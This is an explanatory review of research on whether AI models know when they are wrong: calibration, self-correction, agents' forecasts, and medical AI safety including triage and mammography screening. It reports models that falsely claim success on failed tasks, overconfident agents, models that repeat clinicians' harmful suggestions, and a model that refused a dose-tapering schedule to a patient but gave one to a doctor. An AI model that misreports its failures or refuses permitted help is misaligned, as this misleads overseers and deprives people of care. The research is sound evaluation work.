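A system that knows a case is too hard should decline it, but ordinary tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On an ordinary test, even a random guess at a birthday would have about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

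Scoring by accuracy can rank the more harmful system first. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong almost four times as often, 76.8% of the time compared with 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

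Their remedy, which builds on older exam-marking schemes, is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the confidence threshold for answering. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

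| Answer only if more than this confident | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a slip that the 2026 paper corrects. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56, which reverses their order.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four, in one case from 71% to 61%, but raised all four scores when each wrong answer lost a point. An employer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

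Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They generally declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

A single penalty still treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. An evaluator who has already set severity weights can use them to decide when the system should escalate. Suppose a minor error counts as one unit of harm, a grave error as 1,000, and handing a case to a person as two. The system should act alone only if the expected harm is below two units. If it is 99% sure of a dose but the other 1% is the chance of a fatal overdose, the expected harm is ten units, so it should escalate. If it is only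 60% sure which branch of the pharmacy a patient uses, it can go ahead, because choosing the wrong branch is a minor error and the expected harm is 0.4 units.

People rarely state a penalty when they give a system work, so the evaluator should also test it with the job's ordinary instructions. The results should include the share of cases the system handled alone, since a system that escalates everything makes no uncaught errors but does not replace anyone.

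## What experiments show about language models noticing their errors

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models can partly judge whether their answers are correct. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), early models gave well-calibrated scores on many multiple-choice questions and judged their own answers rather well. But in 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside help, and Theron's *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) adds that their answers often get worse when someone asks them to reconsider. These findings are compatible, because a model may give a doubtful answer a low score and still be unable to produce a better one.

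Those models are several generations old, and later work has qualified both results. Calibration varies by task, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse. Models mostly overstate their confidence when they give it as a number. A 2024 survey that Theron cites concluded that the main obstacle to correction is detecting the error. Another study from that year found that models could not locate their reasoning errors but could fix them once someone showed them which step was wrong.

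### How a model can notice that its answer is wrong

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. If it always picks the most probable piece, a confidence signal taken from those same probabilities will always favour the answer it chose, so the signal cannot reveal that the answer is wrong.

In April 2026 Kumaran and colleagues proposed that models also have a partly separate signal that evaluates an answer once it is complete. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. For example, someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and then recognise that it is wrong.

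In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer, said whether it was correct, and answered the question again. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it noticed about a third of its errors. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second, which means it made about 15% fewer errors.

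Among the wrong answers, the original probabilities did not help predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48, where 0.5 is chance). The model's stated confidence predicted this better (0.74). Its internal activity at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to check it, was the best predictor (0.89 or more).

The internal signal separated the errors the model would reject from those it would approve, so the errors it missed probably produced a signal much like that of correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the model internally detected the errors it went on to approve. Engineers who monitored this signal might catch mostly the same errors that the model already rejects when asked.

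To test whether the signal helps cause error detection, Kumaran and colleagues altered the model's internal activity. When they blanked out the answer by replacing its pieces with averages, the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at two later positions had no effect, even though the researchers could read out similar information there.

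Removing the line-break signal alone also had no effect, because the last piece of the answer carries much of the same information. Removing both did more damage than removing only the last piece, so the line break is one of at least two places where the model holds its evaluation.

The main results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Both models answered without writing out any reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may use the same signal to decide when to try again, but did not test this.

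Training a model to state its confidence may not help it notice the errors it makes confidently. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training ones, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they answered, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would still state high confidence.

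In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 leading models for self-knowledge on six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The models seem to recognise questions that are hard for models in general, but not those that they individually get wrong. If so, a system may refer a famously difficult diagnosis to a person, yet fail to notice its own mistake about a drug interaction that other models get right.

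### Noticing an error while making it

Theron tested whether models notice errors as they write. Four small open-weight models made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in all the work so far. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Theron checked 30 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 28.

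The study analysed 2,017 flawed solutions, each to a problem that the same model sometimes solved. At the step where a model first went wrong, its average confidence in its work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Even Llama's drops were weak evidence of an error, since they also happened at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

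Theron then cut the solutions off at the first error, replaced the models' stated confidence with a tag of either 95% or 10%, and had the models continue from there. To measure how much harm false alarms do, Theron did the same at correct steps.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions analysed | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Stated confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
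| Right answer after an error, 95% tag | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Right answer after an error, 10% tag | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Right answer after a correct step, 95% tag | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Right answer after a correct step, 10% tag | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

The low-confidence tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, although it did not identify the error. The models could respond to a signal of doubt but almost never produced one themselves. Adding an instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence fell below 50% raised the best correction rate to 38.5%, which still left most errors uncorrected.

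The tag also made models abandon sound work. An outside monitor that inserts it helps only if enough of its warnings are right:

break-even share of correct warnings = loss at correct steps ÷ (gain at wrong steps + loss at correct steps)

For Llama, at least 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the monitor's warnings would have to be right. If one step in ten is wrong and the monitor catches every error, flagging more than about 9% of the correct steps would do more harm than good. Mistral gains less from the tag, so at least 67% of the warnings would have to be right.

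These results concern models with 7 to 15 billion parameters that rated themselves during a task. Theron did not ask them to review the same solutions afterwards, so they may detect some of these errors when they are not also writing. Gemma detected a third of its errors when it reviewed finished answers, but it is a larger model and its task was different.

### Noticing, locating and correcting

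Li's January 2026 study found that models can notice most of their errors and still correct few. It also tested whether they can locate those errors. Two of the three models tested are old, GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (2024), and the third was an unspecified version of DeepSeek-Chat. Each attempted 500 school maths problems.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
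| Errors | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Noticed | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Corrected without a hint | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Corrected with a hint about the location | 15% | 13% | 27% |

The hints were the models' own guesses about where they had gone wrong, which may explain why two of the models did worse with them. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without.

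Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and it is hard to trust the classifications of a model that detects only one error in ten.

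In up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and Claude corrected 61%. Li ran this test only on wrong answers, so it cannot show how many right answers the extra rounds would have spoiled. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested both right and wrong answers and found that self-correction corrected more answers than it spoiled. The models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time, but with each round they got worse at recognising the correct answers still under review, and larger models were not consistently better.

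Noticing an error does not guarantee a better second attempt. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, models that had caught their own mistake often repeated it.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Newer models working as agents also overestimate their success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three then-leading models. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, and another did so after inspecting the finished code.

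| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The forecasts hardly separated successes from failures, and they were no better when the model had seen the finished code. The differences between the two AUROC rows could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raised the reviewing model's confidence. Forecasts made midway through the work were no more useful, since Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, by about as much in those that succeeded as in those that failed.

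Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. With the standard instructions, reviewers gave 72% of failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success, and telling them to look for bugs cut this to 45%. In one case, a reviewer with the standard instructions gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the result and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad code, so it did not make failures easier to identify.

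*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and all of them were overconfident. Overconfidence seemed to decrease as Claude models became more capable, but not in the GPT or Llama families.

More recent results also differ by developer. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and then guessed their scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes guessed scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than ten points. On one very large program, both recognised that the work had gone badly but guessed around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. If an employer had set the agents to escalate any work they rated below 60%, neither of these failures would have been escalated.

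*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% confident in almost all its answers, while Fable 5's confidence varied more. Under one provisional scoring method, about half of the six models' wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, though according to the paper this share depends on the scoring.

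*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used a much narrower task, identifying which answer a teenager had written. Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was only 67%. Three of the six models did no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. Underconfidence like Fable 5's wastes reviewers' time on good work, but it is much less dangerous than those three models' overconfidence.

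### Whether a model reports its failures

A model may fail to report an error even when it can detect it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to combine four numbers to reach a given result. The models had already learned to say when an attempt had failed. Further training rewarded only correct solutions.

Twenty runs of this training on the same small model produced versions that solved 34% to 49% of the problems but reported 26% to 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only tiny rounding errors, made the share of reported failures vary from 19% to 85%. In a larger model with seven billion parameters, 2% to 59% of failures ended with a false claim of success, depending on the training run.

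An employer therefore has to test each new version of a system for honest reporting, even if its accuracy has not changed. Honest reporting seems to vary between training runs because the training goal leaves it out. When Feng and colleagues trained a model to begin with a polite phrase but gave it no rule for when to do so, use of the phrase also varied widely between runs. Once they tied the phrase to a clear cue, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

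Developers can reduce the problem. Feng and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, which made its reporting much more consistent, though the smallest models then solved fewer problems. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a more direct method, training on 770 examples in which an assistant gives a right or wrong answer and then, when asked, says truthfully whether it was true. The researchers supplied the wrong answers instead of using the model's own mistakes, so this training may teach a model to admit errors without teaching it to find them.

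### How models compare with people

Few experiments give people and models the same test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models and one volunteer answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), and the volunteer had 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

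The near tie hides a difference. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had simply stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, their Brier scores would have been:

Gemini: 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143

Volunteer: 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208

The volunteer's actual score was about half of that figure, whereas Gemini's was only 28% lower. The model knew more answers, but the person was better at telling which answers were right. However, this was only one person, and a quarter of the questions were designed to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, which makes it easy to recognise a guess.

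People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on difficult ones, according to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Three older models, including GPT-4o, adjusted their confidence to difficulty even less than people do. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layperson changed its confidence but not its accuracy. The models became less overconfident when they rated their chances of being right and answered the question in separate steps.

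*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had done. The study did not find this limitation in people. But the newly trained doctors in the earlier experiment also gained little from feedback on difficult cases. These comparisons use quizzes, so they do not show whether a model would notice more of its errors than a nurse or a clerk would during ordinary work.

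### Do models notice grave errors less often?

Most of these experiments count every error the same, so they cannot show whether models miss a larger share of their grave errors than of their minor ones. Li's "deep" errors are not a substitute for grave ones, because a shallow slip such as an extra zero in a dose could kill a patient, while completely misreading a homework problem does little harm.

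Few studies grade errors by severity, and the closest to a direct test is about emergency triage. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) gave 11 models conversations with simulated patients, based on real hospital records, and asked them to choose one of five levels of urgency. They counted an error as severe if a model put a patient from one of the two most urgent levels into one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors.

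For most of the models, escalating low-confidence cases would therefore give little protection against the worst triage errors. But Zhu and colleagues compared severe errors only with correct answers, so they did not show that severe errors are harder to notice than milder ones. They also treated the triage level the hospital had recorded as correct, though it may sometimes have been wrong.

Other medical tests found confident errors but did not grade their harm. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six models on brain scans and found that, depending on the model, 33% to 46% of answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that higher confidence went with lower accuracy on Arabic medical questions.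 *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that, outside medicine, models were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong.

Two radiology studies each include part of a better test. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), specialists graded the likely harm of 572 wrong answers and put 31% in the most severe grade. The study assessed severity separately from agreement between models, so it does not show whether disagreement warned of the worst errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* defines "dangerous overconfidence" as a wrong, clinically risky answer for which the model's confidence passes an 80% threshold. An evaluator could compare how often high-risk and low-risk errors pass that threshold.

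Some evidence suggests that models' more serious warnings deserve more attention. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models look for errors in AI-written work and label each finding by severity. When a model reviewed its own work, the published percentages imply that about 55% of the findings it labelled critical were real errors, compared with 33% of the major findings and 18% of the minor ones. This is a reason for staff with little time to read the critical findings first. These figures do not measure what share of the critical errors the models found, and the models assigned the severity labels themselves.

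A reviewer can also notice a grave error and mistake it for a minor one. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that both AI models and trained experts often spotted major translation errors but underrated their severity. A system that escalates only the errors it rates as grave will let these through.

Gemma 3 27B noticed only about a third of its own errors in the trivia experiment. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), it caught 85% of the faults that researchers had planted in the work of clinical agents, with no critical misses. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

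A direct test would need roughly 100 natural errors of each grade to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if a system noticed 60% of its minor errors but only 40% of its grave ones. The machine in the invented example would have to handle more than 30,000 ordinary cases to produce that many.

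## Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have done a lot of work on grading AI's errors by the harm they could do. Hospitals and health authorities have also begun to hand parts of doctors' jobs to AI, which provides some evidence about the errors that get through in practice.

### How often AI advice could cause severe harm

NOHARM, the test of AI medical advice, is based on real requests for help, unlike the written vignettes in the ChatGPT Health dispute. More than 80% of the severe errors in the test were omissions. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists and changed some details to protect the patients. The 2026 version has 100 cases and 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

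The researchers asked eight AI models for good and bad suggestions for each case and condensed them into a list of 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three doctors rated each action independently, producing 12,747 ratings. A system makes an error if it leaves out an action that the doctors considered necessary or recommends one they considered harmful. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it drops to the grade below.

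In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a slower infusion after giving her other drugs to prevent a second reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

Researchers tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Because the rates vary so widely between systems, a hospital has to test the product it would use rather than judge AI in general.

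Wu and colleagues may have undercounted severe errors by requiring all three doctors to agree, which excludes disputed ones. They may also have overcounted errors, because the AI grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A doctor who reads the advice can fill such gaps, but a patient might not know how, so strict grading is more appropriate for judging a replacement than for judging an assistant.

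The 1,100 tasks also provide less evidence than 1,100 independent cases would, because results for variants of the same case are correlated (0.5 to 0.85). If severe errors are correlated as strongly, the test is equivalent to 116 to 183 independent cases after the standard correction for repeated runs. A system with a measured severe-error rate of 2.9% could then easily have a true rate twice as high.

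Wu and colleagues use the figure for doing nothing to argue that the status quo can be harmful too. The comparison is fair when a patient would otherwise get no advice, and every system did better than doing nothing. But the advice is largely about which tests to order and which drugs to prescribe, and a patient without a doctor could not act on most of it. The patients in these cases also had a primary care doctor, and a specialist had answered that doctor's question.

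### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 general physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases, with no AI for two, access to GPT-5.4 for two and any resource they liked for two. The score combined how much of a plan was appropriate with how much of the necessary care it included, and weighted mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24.

Access to AI improved the physicians' scores modestly, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out good advice it gave them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's responses to them.

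The result gives some support for replacement, because it suggests that a hospital cannot assume a doctor will improve on a model's plan. But it also suggests that keeping both would be best, since the doctors and the model each identified necessary actions that the other missed. The doctors in the trial did not achieve this benefit, though better training or a better-designed tool might help.

The trial does not show that models make fewer grave errors than the people they would replace. Its main measure was the combined score, so a very thorough plan could outscore a shorter one despite having one more severe error. Wu and colleagues weighted severe harm 24 times as heavily as mild harm because those weights gave a stable ranking of the models, not because they had judged severe harm to be 24 times as bad. The human standard is also low for some purposes. The physicians were generalists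 answering questions that other generalists had referred to specialists, so the trial cannot show whether a model could replace the specialist.

Review by a second model improved the results if the reviewer was strong. Some combinations of models did no better than the best single model. Models that reviewed work from another developer's model scored on average 2.6 percentage points higher than models that reviewed their own. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can miss errors in its own work that another model would catch.

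A test based on doctors' questions may not show what a system would tell patients. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes 22 pairs of scenarios, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping alprazolam suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing the dose but refused to give one to the patient, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription.

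All five models in the comparison left out more when the question came from a patient. The average gap was 0.38 points on a five-level scale of harm from omissions, or 0.22 points according to a second AI judge. Gringras chose scenarios likely to make models overcautious, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, an evaluator should test a system with questions from the people who will use it.

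Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, rewrote patients' questions as neutral medical descriptions. The models' lists of possible diagnoses became more plausible on average but included fewer of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

### Unsafe steps behind correct diagnoses

A system can reach the right diagnosis after making decisions that could have harmed the patient. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the information available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. Clinicians graded a sample of these decisions, and the researchers used the grades to estimate rates for all of them.

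| Source of cases | Correct diagnoses reached through at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at a Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 43% to 67% |
| Heart patients at a US hospital | 76.2% | 60% to 88% |
| Written cases from several specialties | 39.6% | 26% to 55% |

The most common failure at the Chinese hospital was leaving out an urgent action. The share of decisions that could cause moderate or severe harm rose from about 23% at admission to 29% just before discharge, when an error may send a sick patient home.

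Diagnostic accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Chinese cases, but more of its correct diagnoses followed a potentially harmful decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced model in the study, got 91.6% of diagnoses right, but 35.2% of those correct diagnoses followed a potentially harmful decision. On the US and written cases, the researchers tested only weaker systems that they could run themselves, so the 76.2% figure is weak evidence about leading models.

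These figures do not show that AI is more dangerous than doctors, because no doctors made the same decisions under the same conditions. Doctors also make many serious diagnostic errors, and some of their correct diagnoses probably follow unsafe decisions too. The replay may also have put the AI at a disadvantage, because a system that ordered a test the hospital had not done had to continue without the result.

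The rates depend on who grades the harm. In a pilot study, ten clinicians graded the same 50 errors and hardly agreed on which could cause moderate or severe harm (kappa of 0.16). In the main study, the AI judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' grades implied 23.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore based their main results on the clinicians' grades.

### Why a doctor's review catches less than it promises

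A hospital worried about such errors may have a doctor check the system's work. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which the AI made 115 actively harmful recommendations. Review kept only 42% of these out of the final medical record, and the other 67 reached it.

Reviewing AI advice can also make a doctor's judgement worse. In a 2026 trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. An employer therefore cannot estimate how many AI errors a doctor will catch from how well that doctor diagnoses patients without AI.

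Omissions are especially hard to catch. A treatment plan that leaves out a vital blood test can read as well as a complete one, so the reviewer has to think of the test unprompted. Wu and colleagues add that people come to trust a system that is usually right, which makes its rare harmful errors harder to notice.

When the reviewer notices an error, rejecting the AI's decision is often not enough. Chen and colleagues gave the systems different kinds of feedback on 150 errors and had them continue each case.

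| Result | Told only to reconsider | Told what was wrong, what to do and why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Fixed it and made no other potentially harmful decision at that stage | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| Made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful error within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The explanations worked much better, but the reviewer has to know the right decision to give one, which means doing much of the work the system was supposed to take over. The reviewer also has to keep monitoring the system after correcting it. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the new errors arose because the systems kept applying the correction after new test results had made it outdated.

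Having AI check the doctor instead is also risky, because models tend to defer to doctors. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published medical cases with a clinician's notes that included harmful next steps. They ran each case 20 times on 21 versions of eight models.

| Potential harm of the clinician's suggestion | Share of suggestions the average model repeated | Share it repeated in more than half of the runs |
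|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most of the models were less likely to repeat more dangerous suggestions. This is mildly encouraging, but the models were responding to someone else's errors, so the result may not apply to their own. Lopez and colleagues point out that keeping only the advice that appears in most runs would remove many harmful suggestions. The models differed widely. GPT-4o, an older model, repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

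Even a reviewer who thinks independently will miss errors if the doctor and the AI find the same cases difficult. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap, but know of no hospital that has published the figures for its own cases. The studies they cite have mixed results. On 2,133 written cases, doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from one another. In mammography, though, tumours that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

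Measuring the overlap between doctors' errors and a system's would take many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a system if it and the doctors are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With the error rates in their invented example, a doctor and a system whose errors were independent would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts check that many cases, so they may have to pool their data.

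### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial avoided much of this difficulty by counting the cancers that neither the radiologists nor the AI caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI therefore replaced one of the two radiologists for most women.

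The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They approximate uncaught grave errors well because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some were not yet visible at the screening and so are not errors, but random assignment should spread these evenly between the two groups.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
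|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard. The trial shows that using AI this way is probably not much worse than having two radiologists, and may be better. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

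The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less direct evidence of safety. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It rises when screening finds more cancers, even if some would never have harmed the patient and just as many are missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit was real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It also reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

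Interval cancers take years to count, so the researchers needed an earlier sign of whether the system was missing more cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, they checked the results for the first 80,033 women, and screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. A hospital that replaces a person with AI could also use a quick measure to detect an obvious decline while it waits for the slower count of harmful misses.

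A newer version of the software would not necessarily have reduced interval cancers further. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

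### The dispute over replacing radiologists

Results like these have revived an old argument about whether hospitals still need radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace many radiologists with AI now. Seth, a radiologist who works for the AI company Rad AI, quotes and disputes this claim in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. He notes that hospital leaders who favour replacement point to lower costs and to AI's performance in breast screening.

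*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives supporters some strong evidence. It tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the scan. It also found a quarter of the interval cancers. However, it raised slightly more false alarms, about 57 per 1,000 healthy women instead of 48. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%.

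Seth mainly objects that radiologists do more than look for one disease in one kind of image. They interpret a scan in light of the patient's history and earlier scans, and a complex scan may show dozens of organs. He says most AI tools look for a single problem and that success in controlled tests often does not carry over to ordinary hospitals. The British study partly supports his point about ordinary hospitals. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, its scores shifted enough that they had to reset the cutoff for calling a scan suspicious.

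He also argues that removing the radiologist makes it unclear who is responsible for an error, since vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. This could weaken the incentive to find and fix errors, though it would not make any one error worse. His point that hospitals are hiring more radiologists is less convincing. It shows that earlier predictions of mass replacement were wrong, but hospitals may be hiring because they need more scans read.

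The evidence supports replacing the second reader in breast screening much better than it supports replacing radiologists in general. The Swedish trial kept one radiologist on every scan, so it cannot show how many cancers the AI would miss if nobody checked its work. According to AJMC, Gommers herself concluded only that the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. Katz's claim would need support from similar trials for other kinds of scan, including trials in which no radiologist reads the scans that AI classifies as safe.

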